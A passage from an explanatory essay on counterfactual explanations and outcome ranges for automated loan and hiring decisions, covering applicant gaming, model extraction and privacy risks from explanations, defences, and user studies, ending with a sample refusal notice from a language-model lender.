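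Their main example is a hospital that admits visitors according to their predicted risk of having Covid. Cough drops hide a symptom and lower the prediction, while a vaccination lowers the risk itself. They compared the two kinds of advice on simulated people in several prediction tasks. The table shows percentages of the people who followed the advice, and costs in units that differ between tasks. A "refitted model" is another model of similar accuracy trained on the same data.

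| Task | Advice | Really improved | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by a refitted model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | Ordinary counterfactual | 0 | 100 | 76 | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98 | 98 | 98 | 11.23 |
| Covid risk | Ordinary counterfactual | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Covid risk | Improvement-focused | 95 | 95 | 95 | 1.97 |
| Artificial data, all features causal | Ordinary counterfactual | 41 | 100 | 60 | 3.08 |
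| Artificial data, all features causal | Improvement-focused | 95 | 100 | 99 | 4.08 |

In the programming task, the advice from ordinary counterfactuals was to make one's profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, look busier. The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or more experience, which took about eight times as much effort. An applicant who only wants to be accepted might reasonably prefer the first kind, at least until the company changes its model. In the Covid task, refitting the model didn't expose the gaming at all.

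These results show the method at its best, because the researchers built the data and knew what caused what. A real lender would need at least a diagram of the causes that leaves out no common causes.

The method also changes what a lender commits to when it stands by its notice. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a lender could promise to honour a counterfactual for a set period. König and colleagues call such a guarantee "a binding commitment to misclassification" if the advice doesn't make people better borrowers. Promising to honour advice to pay off loans will therefore cost a lender much less than promising to honour advice to install a landline, which doesn't make anyone a better borrower.

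The explanation should still include the landline. It is bad advice, but it gives the applicant a good reason to complain, since she lost three points over something that doesn't affect whether she repays. König and colleagues likewise recommend additional explanations for people who want to contest a decision. A lender could give the full range and mark the changes it recommends. Giving only the recommended changes would provide it with a respectable excuse for hiding the features it would least like to defend.

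### When many people follow the same advice

One applicant's new landline makes no difference to a lender's data. If thousands of refused applicants install one, landline customers as a group will repay less reliably than before, and the lender's next model will give fewer points for landlines. People who followed the advice may then be refused again.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call advice *performatively valid* if, however many people follow it, the best model trained on the new data still accepts everyone the old model would accept. They prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can fail this test in only two ways. Both involve features that are effects of the quality being predicted, as GitHub activity is an effect of programming skill. The advice may tell people to change such an effect, or it may tell them to change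 only causes while the model or the advice itself still depends on an effect.

An example in the paper shows how even advice to get a degree can fail:

- Half of all job applicants have a degree, and 55% of them are qualified. Of those without one, 45% are qualified.
- Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub. Without a degree, only qualified people are.
- The model refuses people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. None of them is qualified.
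- They all get degrees and become active on GitHub. About 18% of them are now qualified, but on paper they look just like the original degree holders.

If these newcomers make up 20% of the data for the next model, only about 43% of the people with a degree and GitHub activity are qualified. The next model therefore rejects everyone in this group, including people who had their degrees all along. By the same calculation, this happens whenever the newcomers make up more than about 7% of the data.

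Advice to change only causes remains valid if the unobserved influences change before the next decision, as a patient's mood might from day to day. It also remains valid if a person's old and new data give the same information about those influences, as in many simple models, including linear ones with added random noise.

König and colleagues tested whether people who follow a model's advice are still accepted after the model is updated. They used five kinds of artificial data and real data about students' first-year college grades, and a third of the data for the updated model came from people who had followed the advice. On the college data, the acceptance rate of these people fell by nearly 80% if they had followed ordinary counterfactuals. It fell as much if they had followed Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse, which accounts for knock-on effects but still aims only at acceptance.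 Acceptance rates stayed the same in every setting for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the 80% drop is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for lenders.

### When real improvement still leads to more mistakes

An ordinary counterfactual takes people to the decision boundary, where a model's predictions are least certain. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves that moving people there makes even the best possible classifier less accurate when false positives and false negatives count equally.

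In their example, half the population belongs to the good class and half to the bad class, and the classifier's error rate is about 0.1. Everyone it refuses then moves to the nearest accepted input. If these people become like others at the boundary, the error rate rises to 0.31, because half of them still belong to the bad class. If their classes don't change, it rises to 0.5, because the classifier now accepts everyone, including the half of the population in the bad class.

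The figure of 0.31 overstates the harm to a lender. An applicant whose chance of repaying rises from 10% to 50% becomes a better borrower but adds to the error rate, because refusing her would have been wrong 10% of the time and approving her is now wrong 50% of the time. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez instead measure profit, and a refusal earns nothing. A lender whose threshold is at its break-even point therefore loses nothing on average by lending to people who have truly reached it. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. The borrowers who default may still regret getting the loan.

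On US census data, Fokkema and colleagues found that the error rate usually rose, but by very different amounts. With Wachter and colleagues' search, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for logistic regression and from 0.18 to 0.76 for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model. For one collection of decision trees, it fell from 0.15 to 0.05. Nobody can observe how people in a dataset would have turned out if they had changed, so the researchers estimated this with another model. Their results for the Give Me Credit loan data were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

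They also considered a decision maker that expects people to follow the advice. Under certain conditions, it can move its boundary so that it accepts the same people it would have accepted without any advice, as the invented lender did by moving its threshold to 44. If people only change on paper, its accuracy stays the same and everyone's effort is wasted. If they really improve, the decision maker can gain, because some of its customers had to become safer to get the loan.

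Both this result and the degree example assume that a great many people act on what they read. In the simulations by Fokkema and colleagues, the error rate rose in proportion to the share of refused people who followed the advice. A lender whose refused customers seldom reapply therefore faces much less risk.

### Wording that moves a language model

If a language model reads the application, an applicant may be able to game the system without changing any facts. König and colleagues (2022) mention that certain keywords in a CV can correlate with being qualified, although adding them doesn't make an applicant more capable.

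Chen and Xiao, whose overall results for two models came up earlier, also tested which kinds of change matter. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five forms with the same qualifications. Across the main tests of six language models, changing the form reversed between 28.5% and 45.6% of the choices between two candidates. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they broke the reversals down by type:

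| Change to the CVs | Choices reversed (%) |
|---|---|
| Layout errors, as from a badly converted file | 47.2 |
| More polished prose, in the style of an AI assistant | 40.4 |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | 38.0 |
| Redundant extra wording | 25.2 |

The models scored each CV separately, so the order of the candidates can't explain the reversals. But both CVs in a pair changed form together, and a reversal could favour either candidate. The experiment therefore shows that these small models from 2024 were unstable, but not that a candidate would gain by rewriting her own CV. Chen and Xiao cite a 2025 study by Xu, Li and Jiang on language models' preference for AI-written resumes, which points more directly to an advantage applicants could exploit.

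Invented CVs can't show how many real applicants already exploit such effects. Much of the variation is innocent, since people use different templates and get different amounts of help with their writing. An outcome range for savings gives applicants no information about wording, so it is unlikely to make this kind of gaming worse. The lender can reduce the problem by having the language model extract the facts from each letter and using a fixed rule to decide.

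### Whether secrecy would work better

Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy also makes people's behaviour harder to predict. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that people who can't see the rule respond to their own estimate of it, which the decision maker doesn't know. Nearly all methods for resisting gaming assume that people respond to the real rule, so a secretive lender that uses one may protect itself against the wrong behaviour.

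Secrecy is also unfair if only some people can get around it. Suppose the invented lender keeps its threshold of 40 secret, but an adviser has worked it out. A client with 36 points can then gain four more and get the loan, while someone with 39 points and no adviser is refused. Publishing the threshold would let both reach it. The size of this advantage in real lending would have to be measured, but it should grow as good advice gets more expensive.

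A lender that hides its rule also loses real improvements, because people can't pay off the right loan or save the right amount if they don't know the target. If a rule stops working once people understand it, the rule itself may be at fault. Having a landline, for example, was never a good reason to give someone a loan, so an applicant who installs one for the three points is only correcting for the lender's mistake. Miller and colleagues cite an argument by Burrell and colleagues that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to take some control over the rules used to judge them.

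This argument has limits. A spam filter has to use whatever signals are available, and revealing them would help spammers evade it. Hardt and colleagues accept that good decisions may sometimes require secrecy. A lender's fraud checks are probably such a case, and the lender can leave them out of an outcome range as long as it tells applicants that approval depends on passing them.

Some field evidence suggests that decision makers can publish a rule and still rely on it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimated how hard it is for people to change different behaviours and built decision rules that take this into account. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these rules outperformed standard ones. This suggests that people did change their behaviour in response to the rules, since otherwise allowing for such changes would have helped little.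 But comparing two kinds of rule doesn't establish that disclosure itself increased gaming, and the other results on loans and jobs come from proofs and simulations.

A lender could test for gaming by sending an outcome range to a random half of the applicants it refuses and only the legally required explanation to the rest, then tracking repayment among those who reapply and get a loan. If people who had seen a range repaid less often than others with the same score, the ranges would have encouraged gaming.

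## What the range reveals about the model and other people

A rival lender could collect outcome ranges and use them to build a copy of the model (*model extraction*). One detailed notice can be enough to copy a simple points formula, while a neural network takes hundreds. Some counterfactuals also expose facts about the lender's other customers.

### How one notice can reveal a formula

An outsider learns from a refusal how the model treats one application. A counterfactual near the decision boundary also shows roughly where the outcome changes, which is far more useful for copying the model.

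The invented applicant would reach 40 points if their income rose to €37,000 or if their savings rose to €5,000. An outsider who knows that the rule is linear can use these two boundary points to work out the line between refusal and approval. An extra €6,000 of income adds as many points as an extra €3,000 of savings, so a euro of savings counts twice as much as a euro of income. The outsider can then predict the outcome for anyone who also has two loans and 14 months in the job, whatever their income and savings.

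A notice with the edges for all four features would reveal nearly the whole formula. The edge for time in the job is 26 months, so each extra month counts as much as €500 of income. The edge for loans is less exact because loans come in whole numbers. It takes paying off two loans to change the decision, so each loan must lower the score by at least three points but less than six.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove how many counterfactuals it takes to recover a linear rule. One is enough if the lender reports the nearest approved input by straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes in the counterfactual are proportional to the features' weights. If the lender instead adds up absolute differences, as the MAD distance does, their method needs one more counterfactual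 than there are features, or five for the invented lender. If the lender also adds a safety margin of known size, the method needs ten queries, half of them ordinary yes-or-no questions. These bounds assume exact answers and features that can take any value.

### Complex models take more notices

A neural network's boundary can bend, and each nearest counterfactual shows the direction of only one small piece of it. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, analyse smooth boundaries around an approved region without dents or gaps. With n counterfactuals and d features, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original disagree shrinks roughly in proportion to

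n^(−2/(d−1))

With four features, halving the disagreement takes about 2.8 times as many counterfactuals. With 23 features, as in the HELOC home-equity credit dataset, it takes 2,048 times as many. Boundaries with more twists require even more counterfactuals.

In practice, copying a model is easier than this formula suggests. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained small neural networks on three public datasets, then built copies from the networks' decisions and one counterfactual per query. The table shows the percentage of new cases on which the copy and the original agreed when the copier knew the network's design.

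| Dataset | 100 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Decisions alone (number of queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of US adults | 89.0 | 94.2 | 81.3 (8,059) |
| Reoffending in Florida | 87.1 | 92.9 | 71.4 (1,192) |
| Credit card default in Taiwan | 97.1 | 98.6 | 88.5 (4,948) |

The last column is a weak comparison. On the income and credit card data, the copies built from decisions alone predicted the truth about as well as a rule that gives everyone the more common answer, so they may have learned very little. On the reoffending data, agreement rose to 85.0% when the copier tried other network designs. The counterfactuals clearly helped, but a better copier working from decisions alone might have closed some of the gap. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, finds this problem throughout the field.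 Many studies change the copying technique and the explanation together, so it is hard to tell how much the explanation contributed.

How well the copy matches the model also depends on what the copier knows about typical applicants. With no such knowledge, agreement on the income data reached only about 85% after 1,000 queries. Knowing the distribution of each feature separately brought it back to 93%. Copies were also better when each query returned several different counterfactuals, so the variety that Wachter and colleagues wanted for applicants helps copiers too.

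Aïvodji and colleagues received counterfactuals for favourable decisions too, whereas a lender would usually send them only to people it refuses. Dissanayake and Dutta used counterfactuals only for unfavourable decisions. Their method treats a counterfactual as lying near the decision boundary, not as an ordinary approved case. With 400 queries, their copies agreed with the original model on 94% to 99% of test cases across four datasets, compared with 89% to 92% for the earlier method.

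*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that counterfactuals also make it efficient to copy decision trees, both single trees and collections of them, despite their complicated boundaries. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack can recover a tree exactly, often with a tiny fraction of the queries that an earlier method needed. It relies on counterfactuals that are better than any nearby alternative, which practical software doesn't always find.

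### Points, regions and bands

How much a notice discloses depends on its form and on what the reader already knows about the model. The table compares forms by counting how many yes-or-no answers each would replace, using the earlier grid of 401 incomes between €20,000 and €60,000.

| What the lender discloses | Answers replaced if more income never hurts | Answers replaced if the model may have gaps |
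|---|---|---|
| Point: "€40,000 would have been enough" | 1 | 1 |
| Coarse band: "we refuse up to €35,000, approve from €40,000, and the switch lies in between" | 3 | 352 |
| Exact range: "we refuse below €37,000 and approve from €37,000 up" | About 9 | 401 |

The band hides most of what someone copying a simple model would want to know, but it hides much less about a model with gaps, because it still reveals the outcome at 352 incomes. Bands also make the model's weights harder to work out. If the lender also tells the applicant that the decision would switch at a savings level between €4,000 and €6,000, an outsider can work out only that €1,000 of savings is worth between €1,000 and €4,500 of income, when the true figure is €2,000.

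A region can reveal little about the model. In the earlier example, the lender promises approval to anyone with an income of at least €37,000 whose other details are no worse than the applicant's. If the reader already knows which direction helps for each feature, this promise reveals no more than the approval of the worst-placed person in the region, because everyone else's approval follows from it. The promise reveals more if the lender adds that the limits can't be any lower. It also reveals more if the model may have gaps, where it rejects someone better placed than a person it approves, because the reader then learns the decision on every application in the region.

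A region may therefore be the best choice for a lender that has a simple model and worries that rivals will copy it, because a region gives them little more information than a single approval would.

### One notice or many

Sending each person one notice doesn't threaten the secrecy of most models. A single income range, for example, reveals very little about a neural network. A notice covering every feature can reveal almost all of a short points formula, but a lender using such a formula has the least to keep secret, since it contains only a few numbers.

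However, a few hundred refused customers who pooled their applications and notices would supply material similar to that in the experiment by Aïvodji and colleagues. Nobody would have to plan the queries, because those in the experiment did not depend on one another and the copier could have sent them all at once. A comparison website or a credit adviser could easily collect that many applications and notices.

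An unrestricted what-if tool is riskier still, because one user could enter any number of invented applications, including ones far from their own. Unlike a pool of real customers, this user could also concentrate on the parts of the decision boundary that the copy of the model still gets wrong.

A rival with no lending history would gain much more from a copy of the model than an established competitor with its own repayment records. On the income data, the copies predicted real incomes with about 84% accuracy, close to the original's 85%. If the same held for loans, the new lender would get a working credit model without first making the kind of bad loans that the original lender learned from.

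Copying the model can also help applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that people could use a copy built from shared notices to estimate their chances before they apply, since applying for a credit card can lower their credit score. Researchers could also test the copy for discrimination, but they would have to confirm any finding on the real model.

However, people who share their notices reveal private information about themselves. Anyone who knows the points formula and sees that the applicant's income edge is €37,000 can work out that her savings, loans and time in the job add up to three points. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations themselves as sensitive data, with limits on who can read them and how long a company keeps them.

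### Counterfactuals taken from real people

Some methods copy a counterfactual from the training data, using the details of the most similar person who got the better outcome. This is fast, and the result is always realistic because a real person has those details.

*The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls the resulting danger an *explanation linkage attack*. *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) illustrates it with Lisa, a 21-year-old in Brussels who earns $50,000 and can't get credit. The lender tells her that she would have got credit if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Those changes would give her the same details as Fiona, another customer. If Lisa knows from a public register that Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the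 data, she learns that Fiona earns $60,000.

Goethals measured how many people in six datasets had a unique combination of such semi-public details. The share ranged from 3% in US census data to 84% in German credit data. The German figure probably overstates the danger, because few outsiders would know all the details it counts, such as job, property and length of residence.

The proposed remedy is to replace exact details with ranges that fit at least k people in the data. Lisa would then read "three to six years older", which fits three women. But these ranges are meant to hide Fiona, and not every combination within them leads to approval. In the example, the model approves women of 24 and 25 with Fiona's other details and refuses those of 26 and 27, so the advice is wrong for half the ages in the range. Results were better in Goethals's experiments, where 85% to 100% of the combinations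 within the ranges got the desired outcome with k set to 10, depending on the dataset. The quality of explanations fell more for minority groups, because there are fewer similar people to hide them among.

An outcome range avoids this problem if the lender computes it by varying the applicant's own data. The €37,000 edge comes from the model and is not another customer's figure.

### Whether someone was in the training data

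An outsider may also try to find out whether the model was trained on a particular person's record. This is called *membership inference*, and it matters most when membership is itself revealing, as when a model is trained on the records of one clinic's patients.

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) showed that a single counterfactual can give a clue about whether someone was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records a model learns from, so a person whose nearest counterfactual is unusually far away is somewhat more likely to have been in that data. The attacker needs the person's full details as well as the counterfactual.

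In the worst case, on the HELOC data, the test correctly flagged 5.1% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of those outside it. At those rates, if half the people tested were in the training data, about 84% of those flagged would have been in it. If only one in a hundred were, about 5% of those flagged would have been in it. On US census data and hospital records, the test did little better than guessing. The risk grew with the number of features and, when there were many features, with the size of the model.

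The worst case came from C-CHVAE, a method that uses a generative model to produce realistic counterfactuals. Such models tend to produce examples that resemble their training records, so here the clue was an unusually *close* counterfactual. With Wachter and colleagues' search, the test flagged at most 1.6% of the people in the training data. But Dissanayake and Dutta found that C-CHVAE made the model harder to copy. On HELOC, 200 queries produced a copy with 96% agreement from the closest counterfactuals and 82% from C-CHVAE. A lender that switched to C-CHVAE to protect its model could therefore expose its customers more.

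In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated a pool of counterfactuals sent to different people as if it were a synthetic version of the training data, and combined six tests designed for such data. Their attack succeeded without any access to the model, using only the pool and some knowledge of the population, so limiting how often each customer can query the model would not prevent it.

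### What the defences cost the applicant

Most defences make the notice less informative for everyone, including the person who needs it.

| Defence | Protects mainly | Cost to the applicant | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the edge up to the next €5,000 | The model | She aims for €40,000 when €37,000 is enough | Many rounded notices together still narrow down the boundary |
| Add random noise to the edge | The model | She may reach the stated income and get another refusal | Repeated answers average out |
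| Limit the number of queries | The model | None for one notice, but fewer what-if tests | Several accounts, or pooled notices |
| Train the model with differential privacy | People in the training data | The model makes more mistakes, and she may need a larger change | Doesn't prevent copying |
| Vary her own data instead of showing a real neighbour | Other customers' details | The suggested combination may be unrealistic | Doesn't rule out membership inference |

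Rounding is much better than noise because the lender can always round in the safe direction. Suppose the lender instead adds a random amount between −€3,000 and €3,000 to the true edge. Half the time, the figure is too low, and an applicant who saves or negotiates to reach it is refused again. The noise also misleads an honest applicant more than someone trying to copy the model, who can get 100 fresh figures for the same application and average them, usually landing within a few hundred euros of the true edge of €37,000.

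A safety margin does little to prevent copying. In the HELOC test, counterfactuals designed to stay valid when the model changes still produced copies that had 95% agreement with the original after 200 queries.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. A number ε sets its strength, with smaller values giving more protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the whole process of generating a counterfactual meets the guarantee, an attacker's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for people inside and outside the training data, is at most

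1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

At ε = 0.1 this is about 55%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. At ε = 1 it is 82%, which is a weak guarantee.

The lender can apply differential privacy when it trains the model or when it generates the explanation. A privately trained model may be less accurate, but the lender can still give the applicant the model's exact boundary. If it adds the privacy noise to the explanation instead, the stated boundary may be wrong. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) tests both options, separately and together, as defences against model copying. Oksuz and colleagues report that copies built with private counterfactuals were little better than copies built without any, and that the private counterfactuals kept some of their value as explanations. The remaining value may be too little for an applicant who is deciding how long to save.

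A sensible compromise for a lender with an ordinary credit model is probably to send each refused applicant one truthful notice, with the edges of the range rounded in the safe direction. If the lender offers a what-if tool, it can limit the tests to small changes in the user's own application and cap their number. Neither measure stops organized groups from pooling what they learn, but stopping them would mean making the notices useless.

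### Copying a language model's criteria

These experiments provide little direct evidence about language models. Oksuz and colleagues find hardly any mature research on attacks that use explanations of text or language models. Nobody is likely to reconstruct billions of weights from a few hundred loan notices, and a lender that rents its model from another company doesn't own those weights anyway.

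The lender contributes the prompt, which contains its lending policy, and the rule that turns the model's text into a decision. These can be easier to copy than a neural network. If the policy requires savings of €6,000, an accurate savings range comes close to revealing that requirement. A rival that rents the same model only needs to work out the criteria, and a modest number of ranges might be enough for a short policy. This is a guess based on how such systems work, and no experiment here has tested it.

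Randomness in the model's answers makes its threshold somewhat harder for outsiders to work out. In the earlier test, the range had a middle band between €4,000 and €8,000 of savings. An outsider who saw that range would learn the threshold no more precisely than the applicant did, although combining ranges from many applicants could narrow it.

Letting the model write the explanation may be the greater danger. A lender might put past applications in the prompt as examples, or train the model further on customer letters, and a freely written counterfactual could then repeat someone else's circumstances. Showing the applicant a real letter from a similar person would be worse than Lisa's notice, because letters contain illnesses, divorces and employers' names. If the lender measures the range by re-running the model on the applicant's own letter and releases only the figures, the applicant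 sees nothing from other people's letters. The figures still disclose part of the lending policy, but an applicant can hardly contest a decision without knowing something about that policy.

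## Writing the notice and testing it on readers

A lender can measure a range correctly and still mislead an applicant who misreads it. In the largest experiment on how people read these ranges, people who saw ranges understood loan decisions much better than people who saw single points, but no lender had actually refused any of them a loan.

### Ranges against single points

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, analysed answers from 252 American adults recruited online. They trained a random forest on a public loan dataset with four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. The participants imagined that this model had refused them a loan, and worked through explanations of 12 refusals. About half saw counterfactual points, such as a monthly income of $854. The others saw regions,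 such as an income between $412 and $1,013. Each kind of explanation appeared as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines, so there were six groups.

The participants answered four questions of each of these kinds:

- which of two changes, if either, was more likely to get the application approved
- whether the model would accept a new application
- which feature of an approved application would lead to a refusal if it changed slightly

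| Average result | Points | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions marked "very likely", out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

People who saw regions were also more satisfied and trusted the model more. Presentation made no clear difference to understanding, but people shown number lines finished in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people shown sentences. A lender might therefore add a number line to a written notice.

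The questions partly favoured regions by design. For the last kind of question, the researchers moved one value close to the end of the approved range. Only people with a region could see where the range ended. For people with a point, the right answer was "I can't tell", which was not an option. Random guessing would get about 4.3 of the 12 questions right if "very likely" and "somewhat likely" count as the same answer, so people with points did little better than chance.

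Regions also helped significantly with the other two kinds of question, so this flaw doesn't explain the whole gap. The experiment shows that ordinary readers can find and use the extra information in a region, but not that they would do worse with the same information in another form, such as several well-chosen points.

According to the participants' comments, 45 of the 125 people given points judged new applications by how close they were to the point, although a very close application can still fail. Of the 127 people given regions, 59 checked whether each value lay inside its range. This works for applications inside the region, but some people also assumed that the model would refuse everything outside it, or that meeting three ranges out of four meant a fairly good chance of approval. A region guarantees nothing about inputs outside it, so a lender has to state which inputs lead to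 refusal as well as which lead to approval.

Across both groups, 69 people were puzzled about why the model required those values. According to some explanations, they needed to earn less and borrow more, and a few readers suspected a predatory lender. The researchers had told everyone to set aside their own expectations and paid them for correct answers. A real applicant has no such instructions and may dismiss a true but strange range as a misprint. If a range contradicts common sense, the lender should point this out in the notice and find out why the model behaves that way.

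People who felt they understood the explanations usually did understand them better. This is more encouraging than Hong and Roth's experiment, in which a language model's explanations made volunteers more confident but barely more accurate.

### When a list of reasons works better

Understanding an explanation is only part of making a good plan. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked people to play career counsellors for students an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor saw an explanation of the rejection and chose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a three-semester timetable. The student needed to be accepted when she reapplied, and she needed the internship quickly because she was struggling to pay her rent.

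The algorithm that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable. A student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters if the timetable was convenient. If it was inconvenient, the counterfactual took three semesters, even though another successful plan took only two.

Three experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 people, each compared a more detailed explanation with a plain list of the three most important skills in order. The semesters in the table are averages for successful plans only.

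| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted (%) | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, inconvenient timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | List of reasons | 77.2 | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart of each skill's weight | 81.0 | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | List of reasons | 79.2 | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1 | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | List of reasons | 72.3 | 2.01 | 2.36 |

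Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 semesters means that about 10% took two, compared with about 53% at an average of 2.47. Most people given a counterfactual simply followed it, while people given a list more often weighed the student's rent against the employer's wishes. Two counterfactuals clearly raised the acceptance rate, and they also saved time when one of them fitted the timetable. When neither fitted, most people still followed one of them.

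In each experiment, about three-quarters of the participants preferred the more detailed explanation, even when it led to slower plans. A lender that chooses a notice by asking customers which version they like could easily choose the wrong one.

The list of reasons had an advantage here that it would often lack in practice. The employer's rule was a simple weighted sum, and the list ranked the skills by their true weights, so gaining more of a listed skill always helped. Real lists are much less reliable as advice. Cheon and colleagues found that most lists for the FICO lending data contained no feature that could have reversed the decision by itself. Upadhyay and colleagues also designed the inconvenient timetable to make the counterfactual slow. They present the result as proof that counterfactuals can fail this way, but it doesn't show how often they do.

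The study didn't test ranges. A range showing how far one skill could replace another might have helped people find the quick plan, or people might have fixated on the edge of the range, as they did on the single counterfactual. Until someone tests this, a lender should avoid presenting one change as the thing to do.

### What only the applicant knows

The timetable stands for everything that a lender's model leaves out, such as a sick parent or a job with no overtime. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) examined how people choose between possible changes, and reports that the choices of 41 participants closely matched a distance measure weighted by each person's own priorities. Participants explained their choices by how feasible a change seemed, and they differed in how large a change in income or credit score they would accept. They did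 not base their choices on whether the numbers were round, so rounding the edge of a range to protect the model probably won't put applicants off.

A lender could ask about these limits before it computes anything. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose that applicants first mark the features they cannot change, then rank or score the others by difficulty. They also distinguish between changing a feature directly and changing it by changing something else. For example, one person might raise her savings by selling a car, while another could do so only by earning more.

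In their computer experiments, ruling out the features a person couldn't change often led the method to produce less realistic advice or advice that didn't reverse the decision. Including preferences about difficulty worsened the advice less, but it could still include the change a person liked least. Taking personal limits into account also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult and realistic the advice was. A lender that ignores those limits may wrongly conclude that all groups have equally good chances of recourse.

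To avoid prying into applicants' lives, a lender could instead send the range first and let each person propose other changes for it to test.

### Whether the decision seems fair

A notice can also affect whether people accept a refusal as just. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied this with fictional decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. They interviewed 19 people in a laboratory, then ran online experiments with 325 and 65 people.

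They compared four styles of explanation. One gave the influence of each feature, another described a similar past customer, and a third gave statistics for people of the same age or sex. The fourth, which they call *sensitivity*, stated how much each feature would have had to differ to change the outcome, which is close to listing the edges of an outcome range.

The style of explanation mattered mainly to people who could compare several. When each person saw only one, differences between the cases hid any effect of the style. A refused applicant usually gets one notice from one lender, so how just she finds the decision will probably depend more on the facts of her case than on the style of the notice.

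The interviews show why no style pleased everyone. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the explanation offered the alternatives of £2,000 more income or a smaller loan. Another found such exact figures arbitrary and couldn't see why the cut-off was set there. Participants also tended to call an outcome undeserved if the affected person could not have done anything about it.

Binns and colleagues chose not to examine whether the explanations were faithful to a model. Participants might therefore have found a false range just as fair as a true one, so a lender cannot use perceived fairness as evidence that its notice is good. Banks had frozen the accounts of eight of the 19 laboratory participants, but even they were judging somebody else's case.

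### The explanation card

The experiment on regions used a bare list of values. In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed an *explanation card* that adds written instructions for interpreting a counterfactual. They aim to shift responsibility for the interpretation from the reader to the provider. An applicant can't be expected to know what she may conclude from a figure, so the provider has to work it out and write it down.

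In the German credit example, the advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks, and each line after it addresses something a reader might wrongly assume.

| What a reader may assume | What she learns from the card |
|---|---|
| Saving more than 100 DM can't hurt | The advice holds for any amount above 100 DM |
| The advice will still hold if her life changes in the meantime | It holds while she has no checking account, whatever her housing or other credits; a new job or another dependant might change the outcome |
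| Similar people would get the same advice | This is true of similar applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings |

These lines put the monotonicity and stability conditions into words. A computer can insert the limits into a text template, so a lender could produce cards in large numbers.

The sample card still leaves important gaps. An applicant who is 25 and needs two years to save the money can't tell whether the advice will still apply when she is 27. The warning about jobs and dependants doesn't specify which changes would hurt her application. The card also omits how long the bank will keep the model and how to contest the refusal, and she may well wonder why a checking account would count against her.

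Günther and colleagues leave user testing to future work, including tests of which assumptions readers make. They guess that readers given a point will assume that nearby values would also succeed. Comments in the study by VanNostrand and colleagues support this, since many people given points did assume it. Whether a card would correct that assumption is unknown.

### A notice for the invented applicant

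In the version of the example where a language model decides, the lender ran the applicant's letter through the model 20 times at each of four savings levels. A notice based on those results might read as follows:

> **Your loan application of 30 November 2026**
>
> We have refused your application. A language model read your letter, applied our lending policy and made the decision. No employee took part.
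>
> Your letter gives an income of €31,000 a year, savings of €2,000, two open loans and 14 months in your job. If any of this is wrong, you can tell us and we will decide again.
>
> To test how much your savings mattered, we changed the amount in your letter and ran each version through the same system 20 times.
>
> - With €2,000, as now, the system approved the loan once.
> - With €4,000, it approved the loan 3 times.
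> - With €6,000, it approved the loan 11 times.
> - With €8,000, it approved the loan 19 times.
>
> **With €2,000 to €4,000, we would usually refuse. With €8,000, we would usually approve. Between €4,000 and €8,000, we could approve or refuse.** Even €8,000 does not guarantee a loan. Your real chance could be as low as three in four. We have not tested higher amounts.
>
> Everything else in your letter stayed the same, so these results may not hold if you change jobs, earn less or take out another loan, including one to increase your savings.
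>
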